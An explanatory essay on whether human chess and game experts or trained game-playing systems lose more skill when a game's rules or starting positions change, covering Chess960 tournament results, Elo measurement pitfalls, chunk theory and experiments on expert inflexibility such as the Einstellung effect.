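# Whether human experts or trained systems lose more skill when the rules of a game change

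## What is a rule variant, and how is a loss of skill measured?

A rule variant is a version of a known game in which the starting position, the board, the rules or the goal differ from the usual ones. Variants are about as old as games. In Shatranj, an early form of chess from Persia, stalemate (a position in which the player to move is not in check but has no legal move) counted as a win for the other side, whereas in modern chess it is a draw.

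Researchers use variants to find out what a player's skill consists of. A chess master who plays a strong move in a familiar position may remember it or work it out on the spot, and ordinary games seldom show which. The same uncertainty applies to trained systems, which are programs whose skill comes wholly or partly from learning on data or from their own play. When the game changes, whatever depended on the old conditions stops helping. Comparing people with programs also matters in practice, because those who appoint a human overseer, a person who checks a system's decisions and corrects or stops them, often assume that the overseer will judge better than the system in unfamiliar situations. Games are one of the few settings where people can test that assumption with numbers.

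### Five kinds of change

The best-known variant, Chess960, also called Fischer Random or Freestyle chess, changes only the starting position. The pieces on the back rank are shuffled before each game, while the pawns start in their usual places. *Guidelines II. Chess960 Rules*, the official text of the international chess federation (FIDE), requires the king to stand somewhere between the two rooks, the two bishops to stand on squares of opposite colours, and Black's pieces to mirror White's.

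The number 960 follows from these conditions. One bishop can go on any of four light squares and the other on any of four dark ones. The queen can then go on any of the six remaining squares, and the two knights can occupy two of the remaining five in ten ways. The rooks and king fill the last three squares, with the king in the middle, so the total is 4 × 4 × 6 × 10 = 960. The ordinary arrangement is one of them. In castling, the move that brings the king to safety beside a rook, the two pieces finish on the same squares as in ordinary chess, wherever they began. In some starting positions, a player can castle on the first move.

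Bobby Fischer, a former world champion, proposed Chess960 in 1996 to reduce the role of memory. At the highest level, the first 15 to 20 moves of an ordinary game often follow lines that players have studied in advance (Barthelemy 2025, *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex*). Shuffling the pieces' starting positions makes most of that study useless, but general principles still apply.

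Changing the board size changes the distances on the board but not the rules. In Go, two players place stones to surround territory. The standard board has 19 by 19 lines, but people also play on 9 by 9, and the same rules would work on a larger board.

A rule variant changes what a player may do. In no-castling chess, for example, nobody may castle. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) examined this variant and eight others with the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*. The effects of even this small change are hard to foresee. Players might attack more because the opposing king is exposed, or they might find attacking too risky because their own king is exposed as well.

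Variants with an altered goal change how a player wins. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, so Black wins by capturing everything White has. White still wins by checkmate. Horde also changes the starting position, so a variant can belong to more than one category.

The last kind of change is one that nobody announces to the player. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, made such changes to old Atari video games by overwriting values in the game's memory while it ran. In one version of Space Invaders, the protective shields sit one or three pixels further to the right, a shift that people often fail to notice. In one version of Pong, the opponent's paddle stands still after returning the ball. A program that learned from the screen image is not told about either change. Someone who has read a new rule can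 reason from it at once, but a player who has not been told must first notice the change.

### The competitors

Human experts are players near the top of the game under its ordinary rules. For chess, ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) lists the world number one, Magnus Carlsen, at 2804 in December 2026.

A policy network is a neural network that proposes a move from the current position without looking ahead. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained one with about 270 million adjustable numbers to copy the move that the chess program Stockfish rated best in each of more than 500 million positions. The network receives a position as a line of text and returns a probability for every possible move. Nothing forces the move it proposes to be legal, so in a position that is out of distribution, meaning unlike its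 training examples, such a network can break the rules as well as play badly.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, built a similar network that scores each legal move and plays the one with the highest score. It reads every position as a string of exactly 77 symbols, so a position from a ten-by-ten board would not fit. Both networks were trained on the output of a program that looks ahead, but neither looks ahead itself. According to Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, the strongest current network of this sort learned in a similar way, by imitating the moves a searching program chose.

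Search means using the rules to look ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing a move. In the basic version, minimax, as Stockfish's developers explain it, the program lists its own moves and the opponent's replies, scores each resulting position, and picks the move that leaves it best off after the opponent's best reply. It then repeats this one half-move deeper. Because the number of positions soon becomes unmanageable, Stockfish discards most branches early and follows the important ones further. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, combines search with a policy network. The network makes a first guess at the promising moves and estimates who is winning, and the program then tests both by search, playing out continuations. In a tournament of ordinary chess run by Ruoss and colleagues, AlphaZero's policy network alone rated 1777, while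 the full program, with 400 simulated continuations per move, rated 2470.

Stockfish and AlphaZero are both partly trained systems because they contain trained networks. Unlike a pure policy network, they also use rules that a programmer supplied separately. If the rules change, someone has to edit them, but the search will then explore the new game correctly from the first move, even though the network's judgement still comes from the old game. For example, the official Stockfish plays ordinary chess and Chess960, but Horde requires a modified program, Fairy-Stockfish.

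Language models learn to continue text, and they learn about a game from written records and explanations. Ruoss and colleagues included an early one, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, by giving it each game as a written list of moves. Language models are attractive for work on variants because an experimenter can describe a new rule to them in words, as to a person, whereas a chess policy network has no input for such a description.

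### Elo ratings and a worked example

Chess measures strength with Elo ratings. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the expected score between them, where a win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. If d is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the formula is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 100 points raises it to about 0.64, and a lead of 200 to about 0.76. The table in the rating regulations of FIDE (2023) differs slightly from the formula at large gaps. For a lead of 500 points, the table gives 0.96 and the formula gives 0.947. The table also rounds the expected score to 1 for leads above 735.

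Suppose a program rated 3600 faces an expert rated 2800. Both then switch to a variant in which the program loses 500 rating points and the expert loses 200.

| | Familiar game | Variant | Absolute loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program's rating | 3600 | 3100 | 500 |
| Expert's rating | 2800 | 2600 | 200 |
| Gap | 800 | 500 | |
| Program's expected score | 0.990 | 0.947 | |

Absolute loss is the drop in a player's own performance from the familiar game to the variant. By that measure the program has done much worse, though it still wins nearly every game. Over a hundred games, the expert could expect to score about one point against it before the change and about five after.

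A reversal, in which the weaker side becomes the stronger one, happens only if the stronger side's loss exceeds the weaker side's by more than the original gap. Here the program would have to lose over 800 points more than the expert. With the expert at 2600, that means a fall of more than 1000 points. If the two sides start level, whichever loses less is ahead afterwards. A finding that programs lose more than people is therefore little help in judging who plays better in the variant unless the original gap is known.

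The example also assumes that the two losses are known, but a real experiment would have to measure them. A match between the program and the expert in the variant shows only the new gap. A score of 0.947 would fit losses of 500 and 200, 300 and 0, or 900 and 600 equally well. Measuring each loss separately requires something outside the match, such as opponents of known strength in the variant, or a measure that needs no opponent. Mészáros and colleagues used a measure that needs no opponent when they counted how often their network's move was among Stockfish's top choices.

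### Four traps

A rating measures a player's skill relative to a pool of opponents, so ratings from different pools can't be compared directly. In fast games on the website Lichess, the largest network trained by Ruoss and colleagues was rated 2895 against people and 2299 against other programs. If a researcher used the higher rating for ordinary chess and then tested the network in a variant against programs, they could report a loss of about 600 points even if the new rules made no difference.

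Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the discrepancy. People resign lost games, while programs play on and sometimes avoid defeat because the network can fail to make progress in winning positions. Few people on Lichess play programs, so hardly any games connect the two groups. Programs may also take more advantage of the network's occasional tactical mistakes. Miłosz and colleagues add that online ratings are well above those from games over a physical board, and that nobody has tested these networks at the slow pace of classical tournaments.

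Some tournaments produce ratings that cannot show an absolute loss of skill. Mészáros and colleagues ran separate tournaments for ordinary chess, Chess960 and Horde, and their method sets the average rating in each to zero. If every entrant played worse in Chess960 by the same amount, the ratings would not change. The example above assumes, for convenience, that the program has a rating of 3600 on the human scale. Stockfish's developers regard such a rating as almost impossible to measure for their program, because some person would have to get at least a handful of draws and wins against it.

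A variant can also be easier or harder than the original game, which makes a loss of skill difficult to measure. Tomašev and colleagues suspected from AlphaZero's games against itself that some of their variants are "simply harder to play" and require more calculation. A player may make more mistakes in such a variant without having lost any skill.

Difficulty varies even among the starting positions of Chess960. Barthelemy had Stockfish compare the best and second-best moves at each turn of the opening and converted the gap between them, Δ, into a difficulty in bits, log₂(1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀)), with Δ₀ set at a tenth of a pawn. A choice between two almost equal moves scores about one bit, and an obvious move scores almost zero. Over the first ten moves the total ranged from 2.6 bits in the simplest starting position to 17.2 in the most demanding, with ordinary chess near the average. The measure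 rates a choice between two equally good moves as hard, even though it matters little which one the player picks. It rises with the time people spend thinking, so it probably captures effort better than the risk of a harmful mistake. White's advantage also varies, from slightly negative to 0.81 of a pawn at the search depth Barthelemy used, compared with 0.28 in ordinary chess. Experimenters can guard against both kinds of variation by using many starting positions and having each pair of players swap colours.

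Easier variants mislead in the opposite direction. In Freeway, an Atari game about getting a chicken across a busy road, Blüml and colleagues stopped all the cars in one variant. A player who only matches the old score there has done worse than the new game allows. They concentrated on simplifications because, where people keep or improve their scores, greater difficulty is a poor explanation for a program's drop.

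The measured loss also depends on whether a player has practised the changed game. A zero-shot test allows no practice or further training on the changed task, so it measures how much old skill carries over. Tomašev and colleagues instead trained a new copy of AlphaZero from scratch for each variant. Its strong play shows that the method can learn the new game, but not how a chess-trained copy would have coped. People are difficult to test zero-shot because they learn as they play. In the experiment of Blüml and colleagues, each person practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 and then spent 15 minutes on the changed version, which gave them time to adjust. The programs had no further training on the changes. Chess960 is also no longer new to the best human players. ChessBase's *Road to Weissenhaus 2027* (2026) describes the qualifying events for an official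 world championship.

Finally, studies often test novices in place of experts. Someone with fifteen minutes of practice has little specialised skill to lose, so a small drop in their score is weak evidence about a professional with years of habits tied to the usual rules. Blüml and colleagues recruited 128 people through an online platform and deliberately excluded professional gamers, because they might do well at any video game and so make adaptation harder to measure. That choice is reasonable for their question, but they also report the programs' scores as a share of expert human scores taken from earlier work, and those experts never played the changed games.

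## How much skill do chess experts lose in unfamiliar starting positions?

Chess experts perform about 200 rating points worse on problems from unfamiliar openings than on problems from their own, according to the best estimate from decades of research. Unlike the novices in the video-game experiment, these players have specialised skill to lose. However, the estimate comes from ordinary chess. The evidence from Chess960 is mainly tournament results, which show who won but not how much everyone's play declined.

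### Recognition and calculation

A player can find a good move by recognising the kind of position on the board, or by calculating what would follow from each option. In the 1940s the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked five grandmasters and five strong but less accomplished players to think aloud while they chose a move in an unfamiliar position. *Expertise in Chess* (Gobet and Charness, 2006) reports that the two groups looked about equally far ahead and considered about the same number of positions, but the grandmasters chose better moves and chose them faster. De Groot also found that more skilled players remembered far more of a position after seeing it for 2 to 15 seconds. He concluded that experts' knowledge matters more than how much they calculate.

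In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon turned this idea into a theory of chunks. A chunk is a familiar group of pieces that a player recognises and remembers as one unit, such as a castled king with the pawns in front of it. In the original theory a chunk holds at most five or six pieces, and some chunks bring a plausible move or plan to mind. A later version adds templates, larger patterns with a fixed core and slots for details that vary. Nobody can count chunks directly, so estimates of their number are based on computer simulations. These estimates range from 10,000 for a master to at least 300,000 for a grandmaster.

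Calculation matters too. Researchers found that stronger players look further ahead when they included weaker players in their samples. Guillermo Campitelli and Fernand Gobet then tested players on very complex positions, where they sometimes searched ten times as much as players in earlier studies. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* (Chassy and Gobet, 2011) summarises the resulting view that experts rely mostly on patterns when a position is simple or time is short, and calculate extensively when it is complex and they have time.

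Chess960 shuffles the back rank. This should do little harm to calculation, which needs only the rules and the position. Recognition should suffer at first, because few of the chunks experts have memorized match the board, and then recover. The pawns start in their normal places and castling still puts the king and rook on their usual squares, so familiar groups of pieces can reappear once both sides have developed.

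How quickly recognition recovers depends on how closely chunks are tied to particular squares. In *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, Gobet and Simon (1996) showed players mirror images of real positions. The pieces kept their relations to one another, but the players remembered these positions less well. Chunks therefore seem to include location as well as arrangement, so an expert may overlook a familiar formation in Chess960 if it is a few squares to one side of its usual place.

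### Memory for real and random positions

Chase and Simon's best-known experiment tested whether experts remember positions because they have good memories in general or because they know chess. A master, a Class A player (a good amateur, rated 1800 to 1999) and a novice looked at a position for a few seconds and then rebuilt it. The master did much better than the other two on positions from real games, but had little or no advantage when the pieces were scattered at random.

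Gobet and Simon (1996) reviewed later experiments in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* and found that strong players generally kept some memory advantage on random positions, though a much smaller one than on real positions. Most of the individual studies had too few participants to establish this. Many researchers had taken the earlier experiment to mean that an expert's superior memory vanishes without familiar structure, but an experiment that small could easily miss a small difference.

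In *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, Sala and Gobet (2016) extended the question to music, programming, sport and other fields. Experts remembered more than novices in 49 of the 55 experiments they found with random material. In the 28 samples with enough data, the average correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, and for games alone it was 0.42. Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the literature, and correcting for this lowered the overall correlation to 0.29. Squaring the overall correlations shows that expertise is associated with about 17% of the variation in recall before the correction and 8% after it.

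Chunk theory accounts for the small advantage. A few familiar groups of pieces arise by chance even on a random board, and a player who knows more groups will spot more of them. Lane and Chang, in *Chess knowledge predicts chess memory even after controlling for chess experience*, argue that conceptual knowledge also helps in real positions. A player who understands what each side is trying to do can use those aims to organise the pieces. If they are right, experts should keep more of their skill in Chess960 than matching chunks alone would suggest, because plans and principles apply from any starting position.

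Random positions are also a much harsher test than Chess960, where the pieces start in orderly rows and the players then move them with a purpose. Memory is related to playing strength, but they are not the same. In a study of university students described by PsyPost, accuracy in rebuilding real positions was the best predictor of novices' estimated ratings and explained 35% of the variation in them.

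### How many opening moves do masters know?

A memorised opening move helps in only one position, whereas a chunk can help in many. Chassy and Gobet call knowledge of such moves "monochrestic", from the Greek for single use. They describe it as compiled search, because a player who learns the results of other people's decades of analysis does not have to repeat the work.

To estimate how much of this knowledge players have, Chassy and Gobet compared 76,562 games from 2008, between players rated 1600 to 2399, with the tree of known opening moves in the chess program Fritz 12. They found the first move in each game that was outside the tree and assumed that whoever played it had known the line up to that point. If White left the tree on the third move, for example, they credited White with knowing the four half-moves before it.

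Stronger players knew more opening moves. Chassy and Gobet estimated that masters, defined here as players rated 2200 to 2399, have memorised about 100,000 of them, based on their results and an assumption about how many continuations master games offer at each turn.

The estimate is rough because players sometimes find a known move by thinking, which inflates it, and sometimes leave a line they know to surprise the opponent, which lowers it. The sample also includes no grandmasters, whose ratings start at about 2500.

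Chess960 makes almost all of these moves useless, but players do not necessarily lose skill on the same scale. Both sides lose their openings, so neither gains an advantage unless the other relied on them more. Both also keep what Chassy and Gobet call polychrestic (many-use) knowledge, which includes principles, strategies and tactical ideas.

### Specialists outside their own openings

*Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving in expert chess players* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2009) came closest to measuring how much skill experts lose in unfamiliar positions. Chess players specialise in certain openings, so two people with the same rating may know quite different ones. The researchers used this to separate familiarity from general skill. They recruited experts in different openings and gave them positions to remember and problems to solve, some from their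 own area and some from outside it. *No level up!*, a later article on expertise in video games, points out that the researchers also compared players of different strengths, which let them express the effect of familiarity in units of skill.

On both tasks, experts working in their own area performed about as well as players one standard deviation (about 200 rating points) above them in general skill. A player rated 2300 would handle a position from a favourite opening about as well as a typical 2500 player. Chassy and Gobet write that a grandmaster outside her specialism would play only at the level of a master. If only one of two equal players lost 200 points, that player's expected score would fall from 0.5 to about 0.24.

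These two descriptions use different baselines. A player's rating reflects all their games, many of which begin with their favourite openings. If the rating already averages over familiar and unfamiliar positions, the player's skill in unfamiliar positions would be less than 200 points below it.

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet also found that experts considered more alternatives but looked less far ahead outside their own area than within it. Unfamiliar positions therefore affect calculation too. Masters normally use patterns to identify the three or four moves that deserve attention, and without that guidance they have to spread the same effort over more moves.

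The 200 points may not apply directly to Chess960, because the participants solved problems and recalled positions rather than playing whole games. Their unfamiliar positions still came from ordinary chess, so an expert may lose more skill than this in the first moves of a Chess960 game, and less later as the pieces reach familiar squares. The effect also combines memorised moves with chunks that are typical of a particular opening, and Chess960 need not affect the two equally. For the same reasons, the figure is not directly comparable with the roughly 500 points that a small policy network lost in Chess960 when Ruoss and colleagues tested it on Lichess.

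### Are the shuffled positions harder?

Barthelemy's difficulty measure gives little support to another possible explanation, that experts play worse in Chess960 because the positions themselves are harder. Over the first ten moves, the average starting position scores 9.7 bits. Ordinary chess scores 11.2, a higher score than about 72% of the 960 positions.

To see what the bits mean in Barthelemy's model, suppose that two grandmasters choose at each turn between the engine's two best moves, and are more likely to pick the better move when it is better by a wide margin. In ordinary chess, they would choose the better move at all 20 turns about once in 2,400 attempts. From a Chess960 start of average difficulty, they would do so about once in 800. Barthelemy also counted how many different positions can arise after a given number of moves and found that this number grows at almost the same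 rate from every start, so players do not face more possibilities in Chess960 either.

If experts handle the opening worse in Chess960, unfamiliarity is therefore a more likely reason than greater difficulty. This conclusion rests on an engine's evaluations, which may miss things that trouble people, such as pieces that get in each other's way. In addition, Barthelemy's evidence that the measure tracks thinking time comes from online games that he does not describe as Chess960.

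Individual starting positions can still be very demanding. The hardest differs from ordinary chess only in that the knight and bishop have swapped places on each side of the board. A position can also be harder for one player than the other, with a difference of more than four bits in favour of either White or Black. A player's results in a few Chess960 games therefore depend partly on which positions come up.

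### What tournament results show

A search turned up no controlled studies in which grandmasters play both standard chess and Chess960 under the same conditions. The direct evidence comes from competitions, starting with the first official Chess960 world championship in 2019. If Chess960 affected all experts equally, their ordinary chess ratings should predict the results. The table compares each winner's share of the points with the share that the Elo formula predicts. The ratings and semi-final scores come from ChessBase's *Fischer Random World Chess Championship*, and the score of the final comes from FIDE's *Wesley So is the first Fischer Random World Champion* (2019).

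| Match in 2019 | Ordinary ratings | Predicted share for the winner | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsen beat Caruana | 2876 and 2812 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| So beat Nepomniachtchi | 2767 and 2776 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| So beat Carlsen (final) | 2767 and 2876 | 0.35 | 0.84 |

The ratings predicted the first match well and the other two badly. The players' shares of the points need careful reading because the organisers gave more weight to slower games. For example, a single win put So three points ahead (FIDE, *So Stuns Carlsen to Take Early Lead*, 2019). Under ordinary scoring, So's four wins and two draws in the final would be worth five points out of six, while the ratings predict about two. Even if every game had produced a winner, a player with So's expected score would do that well in only about one match in fifty.

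Wesley So may have been unusually good at Chess960, unusually well prepared, or in better form that week. The ratings also came from slow chess, while the final consisted of faster games. He told ChessBase India that it was too early to say who was the best player.

Later results are mixed. In February 2025 the German grandmaster Vincent Keymer knocked out Carlsen and then beat Caruana in the final of the first Freestyle Grand Slam event (The Washington Times, 2025). The reigning world champion in ordinary chess, Gukesh Dommaraju, struggled in two events of that series and skipped a third, according to Firstpost. In December 2025 Levon Aronian beat Carlsen in the final of the last event. Carlsen had five losses there (The Week in Chess, *Freestyle Chess Grand Slam Finals 2025*, 2025), but he still won the series because of his earlier results. When the official championship returned in February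 2026, Carlsen and Caruana were among the four semi-finalists, and FIDE (2026) called Carlsen the clear favourite.

Carlsen's record strongly suggests that skill at ordinary chess matters in Chess960. The upsets are weaker evidence against this than they seem, because organisers mostly invite players from the very top of the rating list, and when ratings differ by only a few dozen points, the lower-rated player often wins in ordinary chess too. This selection also leaves out players with modest ordinary ratings who might excel at Chess960.

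None of these results can measure an absolute loss of skill, because the scores between players stay the same if they all lose the same amount.

### Move quality and thinking time

An absolute loss of skill would show in the players' moves. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and an international master, developed a way to calculate a rating from moves. In the method described in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* (Regan, 2012), a chess program first evaluates the alternatives at each turn. Regan then fits a statistical model to the player's choices. One parameter describes how well the player notices small differences in value between moves, and another describes how reliably the player avoids bad moves.

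The next step matters most for a comparison between variants. Regan does not use the player's average error in the games under study, because those games may have been unusually easy or hard. The fitted model instead predicts what error such a player would make on a fixed set of world championship games, and a formula converts that error into a rating:

rating = 3571 − 15,413 × average error

The error is measured in pawns, scaled so that a mistake counts for less when one side is already well ahead. An extra error of about 0.0065 per move lowers the rating by 100 points.

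Regan's compendium covers ordinary chess matches and tournaments from the nineteenth century to 2012. I found no ratings of this kind for the elite Chess960 events of 2019 to 2026. Producing them would require some changes to the method, because it leaves out the first eight moves of every game. That excludes many memorised moves in ordinary chess, but in Chess960 it would exclude the moves where players have the least experience to draw on.

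Comparing only the moves after the eighth would not separate skill from memory either. Top players often study openings well past that point, so part of their apparent skill on the next few moves in standard chess is memory. A lower rating on the same moves in Chess960 could simply mean that the players had no memorized moves to rely on.

Performance ratings estimated from short events are also imprecise. For the two Candidates tournaments in Toronto, each with eight players and 14 rounds, the University at Buffalo's *General Methodological Issues Seen Via Intrinsic Performance Ratings* gives a margin of error of about 40 to 45 points after averaging eight measurements. For the second half alone, the margin is 60 to 65 points. The opening stage of the 2026 Freestyle championship was about as long, with seven rounds. If researchers compared it with an equally short event in ordinary chess,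 the margin for the difference would be close to 90 points, so they could detect a loss of 200 points but might miss one of 50. The conversion from model to rating also becomes noisy above 2575, as a chart in the University at Buffalo's *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds* shows, and most elite players are in that range.

There is even less evidence about thinking time. The Spectator reports that even elite players need deep thought for the first few moves of a Chess960 game, and an essay published by ChessBase mentions players thinking for a long time about whether a particular pawn can move. Neither gives clock times. In ordinary online games, by contrast, Barthelemy noticed that players made opening moves quickly even when several moves were almost equally good, probably because they had memorised them. A slow start in Chess960 fits that explanation. It shows that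 players can no longer rely on memorised openings, but they may still find good moves by thinking longer.

Players have some time to prepare, because organisers typically reveal the starting position about 15 minutes before play. Before one game of the 2019 final, So spent that time preparing on a laptop with a Chess960 engine, he told ChessBase India. Some of the first moves in elite games may therefore reflect a computer's advice.

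A better test would have the same grandmasters play both games at the same speed, from many starting positions and without preparing with engines. Researchers could compare the quality of moves and the time spent on them, early and late in the game. If the gap closed after the opening, the players would mainly have lost the benefit of their preparation. If they still played worse once the pieces had reached familiar squares, they would also have lost some more general chess skill.

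## Does a change of rules hurt experts more than novices?

A change of rules can hurt experts' play more than novices', but the experts usually remain the better players. The evidence for both claims is thin. The best-known experiment is a 1989 study of bridge, and later research on chess and video games is only indirectly relevant.

### Two predictions

Psychologists have two accounts of what happens to a skill when conditions change, and these lead to opposite predictions about experts. Thompson, O'Camb and colleagues (2023) tested the two accounts against each other in *Robustness of performance during domain change in an esport*.

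According to the over-adaptation account, practice fits a player more and more closely to one task. Experts exploit small regularities that novices never notice, so a change that removes those regularities hurts experts most. Practice also makes procedures automatic, so they become fast, effortless and hard to stop once started. The psychologist Karen Adolph found an example outside games when she studied how infants learn to move. Babies who crawl well avoid gaps they cannot cross, but when the same babies begin to walk, they tend to fall into them.

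According to the similarity account, an old skill helps with a new task if the two tasks call for some of the same abilities and the person recognises this. Experts know their game in more detail than novices, so they should be better at telling which habits still work and which to drop. Research on chunks supports the same prediction. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) point out in *Inflexibility of experts* that experts learn finer distinctions between positions and more possible responses to each, which should make them less likely to get stuck in a routine.

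Both accounts could be true of the same person. A player may see at once that a habit no longer works and still find it hard to suppress.

Whether a change of rules hurts experts more than novices also depends on how the loss is measured, because novices start with less skill to lose. Suppose that experts score 80 points in the familiar game and 60 after a change, while novices go from 40 to 30. The experts have lost twice as many points, but each group has lost a quarter of its score.

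Thompson and colleagues classify the possible outcomes by comparing an expert's performance after the rule change with a novice's. Under partial transfer, the expert's performance falls but stays above novice level. Under non-transfer, it falls to novice level. Only negative transfer, in which it falls below novice level, would reverse the ranking of experts and novices.

### The bridge experiment

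In bridge, two pairs of players first bid for the right to name the trump suit by promising to win a certain number of tricks. Each player then adds one card to every trick. Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had experts and novices play modified bridge against a computer. Some modifications were perceptual and changed only the surface of the game, while others changed its deeper structure.

According to Bilalić and colleagues' summary of the results, the experts had more trouble than the novices adapting to the structural changes, while the perceptual changes troubled the novices more. The usual explanation is that the experts' automatic procedures made it hard for them to create or use new ones. The experts still outperformed the novices in the modified game. In the terms used above, their skill transferred partially, and there was no reversal.

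Later descriptions of the experiment differ on what the structural change was. Wiley (1998), in *Expertise as mental set*, describes a new version of the game with a different bidding procedure. In other accounts, whoever played the lowest card in the last trick leads the next one, instead of whoever won it.

Bidding in bridge depends heavily on conventions, agreed codes that partners use to describe their hands to each other. Experts have memorised many of them and novices few, so a new bidding procedure would resemble Chess960 in mainly taking away something the experts had learned by heart. A new rule about the lead would instead disturb their planning, since good players think several tricks ahead about who will have the lead. A loss of skill after that change would be better evidence that expert reasoning itself is tied to the old rules.

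Neither Bilalić and colleagues nor Wiley reports how large the losses were, so their descriptions of the experiment give only the direction of the effect.

Wiley also describes a study in which experts, unlike the bridge players, did worse than novices. In 1991 Garry Marchant and colleagues gave accountants information about a tax law that disqualified certain standard business deductions. Expert accountants were less likely than novices to correctly apply what they had just read.

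Some other evidence that experts are inflexible is weaker. One experiment found that waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the angle of the water surface in a tilted container, but a more controlled replication found the opposite. Wiley's own experiments used a word-association puzzle in which some items were designed to mislead people who know baseball, and those who knew more about it did worse on these items. This shows that knowledge can get in the way, but a change of rules in an ordinary game need not target experts' knowledge so precisely.

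### Is a game with new rules a new game?

Bilalić and colleagues object to drawing conclusions about experts from the bridge experiment. They argue that changing the rules creates a new game, and that bridge experts "are not experts in that game". On this view, the experiment shows how people cope with moving to a related field, but provides little evidence about whether they are flexible within their own.

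The experts did better than the novices at the modified game, however, so a good part of their skill must have carried over. If the game had been entirely new, the two groups should have started level. Variants differ in how new they are, and experiments on transfer measure that difference. Experts can also lose skill when the rules stay the same, since the specialisation study by the same three researchers found a substantial loss between different openings of ordinary chess.

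The objection fits the accountants even less well. Tax law changes regularly and keeping up with it is part of an accountant's job, so it would be odd to say that abolishing a deduction takes accountants outside their expertise.

Still, Bilalić and colleagues are right that two questions need separating. The first is whether expertise makes people rigid thinkers. They addressed it in their own chess experiments, and it should be tested with problems from the experts' own field. The second is how experts will cope when conditions change. Answering it requires changing the conditions, whatever the result is called, and the bridge experiment did this.

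### The Einstellung effect

Those experiments concern the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution that works stops a person from finding a better one. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water using jugs. He gave people five puzzles that they could solve by the same long method, then two more that they could solve either by that method or by a much shorter one. Over 80% did not notice the shorter method. He then gave them a puzzle that they could solve only by the shorter method, and 64% failed it. In a control group that had skipped the first five puzzles, only 5% failed.

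When the rules change, a player whose habit leads to an illegal move or a lost piece finds out immediately that the habit no longer works. In an Einstellung problem, the old method still works, so nothing prompts the person to look for another.

After a rule change, an expert's old habit can still work even though a better option now exists. A modern chess player who is winning learns to avoid stalemate. Under the Shatranj rule, which makes stalemate a win for the player who forces it, that player might pass up an immediate stalemate to pursue a slower checkmate. The checkmate would usually still succeed, so the player might never notice the missed chance. If castling were banned, a player who castled out of habit would learn of the mistake, because the opponent would object to the illegal move.

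Luchins's participants had practised their method for only a few minutes. To test experts, Bilalić and colleagues showed 34 strong chess players a position that could be won in five moves with a smothered mate, a well-known pattern in which a player sacrifices the queen and then uses a knight to checkmate a king boxed in by its own pieces. The position also contained a less familiar checkmate in three moves. The researchers asked the players to find the shortest way to win and to think aloud, and set no time limit.

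Players who missed the shorter solution, a mate in three, then saw a nearly identical position in which one bishop stood elsewhere, so that the smothered mate no longer worked. All of them now found the mate in three, so they had been able to find it before, but the familiar pattern had kept them from it.

To measure the effect, Bilalić and colleagues gave the position without the smothered mate to 24 weaker players. They repeated the experiment with 36 other experts, using four different tactical problems, a five-minute limit and the more natural instruction to find the best move. The table shows how many players in each group found the better solution. The later experiment combined grandmasters and international masters into one group.

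| Players | Familiar solution available | Smothered-mate problem | Four other problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | Yes | 100% | 92% |
| International masters | Yes | 50% | 92% |
| Masters | Yes | 18% | 69% |
| Candidate masters | Yes | 0% | 35% |
| Class A players | No | 63% | 91% |
| Class B players | No | 13% | 66% |
| Class C players | No | 0% | 47% |

When the position allowed the familiar solution, international masters did about as well as Class A players did without it. Masters matched Class B players, and candidate masters matched Class C players. Each group of experts performed like players rated about 600 points, or three standard deviations, lower. A player rated 600 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 0.97 per game.

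The strongest players were the least affected. All six grandmasters found the mate in three, although a statistical model fitted to the results puts an average grandmaster's chance at only 64%, which suggests some luck. In the other four problems, top players more often saw the better move straight away. When they did not, they usually found it after a few more seconds, while candidate masters usually missed it.

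The figure of three standard deviations is approximate. The groups in the smothered-mate experiment were small, and the 50% for international masters was three people out of six. Candidate masters and Class C players both scored zero there, so that comparison cannot show how far the candidate masters had fallen. The size of the effect also depends on the problem. On an easier fifth problem, every expert found the better move despite the familiar alternative.

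Part of the effect may come from players stopping early because a familiar solution makes further thought seem unnecessary. Without the smothered mate, masters took an average of 44 seconds to find the mate in three, and candidate masters took 120. With it available, the players who failed looked for an alternative for only eight or nine seconds. Bilalić and colleagues reject the idea that these players tried less hard, because those who succeeded did not search for longer. But someone who normally needs two minutes to find a move is likely to miss it in eight seconds, however hard they try.

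While it lasts, fixation on a first idea also seems to misdirect the search for others. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet recorded the eye movements of expert chess players as they tried to solve a problem. The first idea continued to bias their attention even when they believed they were looking for alternatives.

Experts are poor at predicting how strong the effect will be. Twelve experts who had seen both solutions to the smothered-mate problem guessed that 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter one. The actual figures were 18% and 0%.

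In a further experiment, closer to a change of conditions, Bilalić and colleagues showed 12 specialists in one opening a position in which a standard plan works, then one in which a bishop on a different square spoils it. All 12 solved both. In a third position the bishop was still on the bad square, but a knight had also moved, which made the plan good again. Four of the five grandmasters found the plan, and none of the seven other players did. Most of those seven considered it but rejected it, because they were still applying an exception they had learned after the reason for it had gone.

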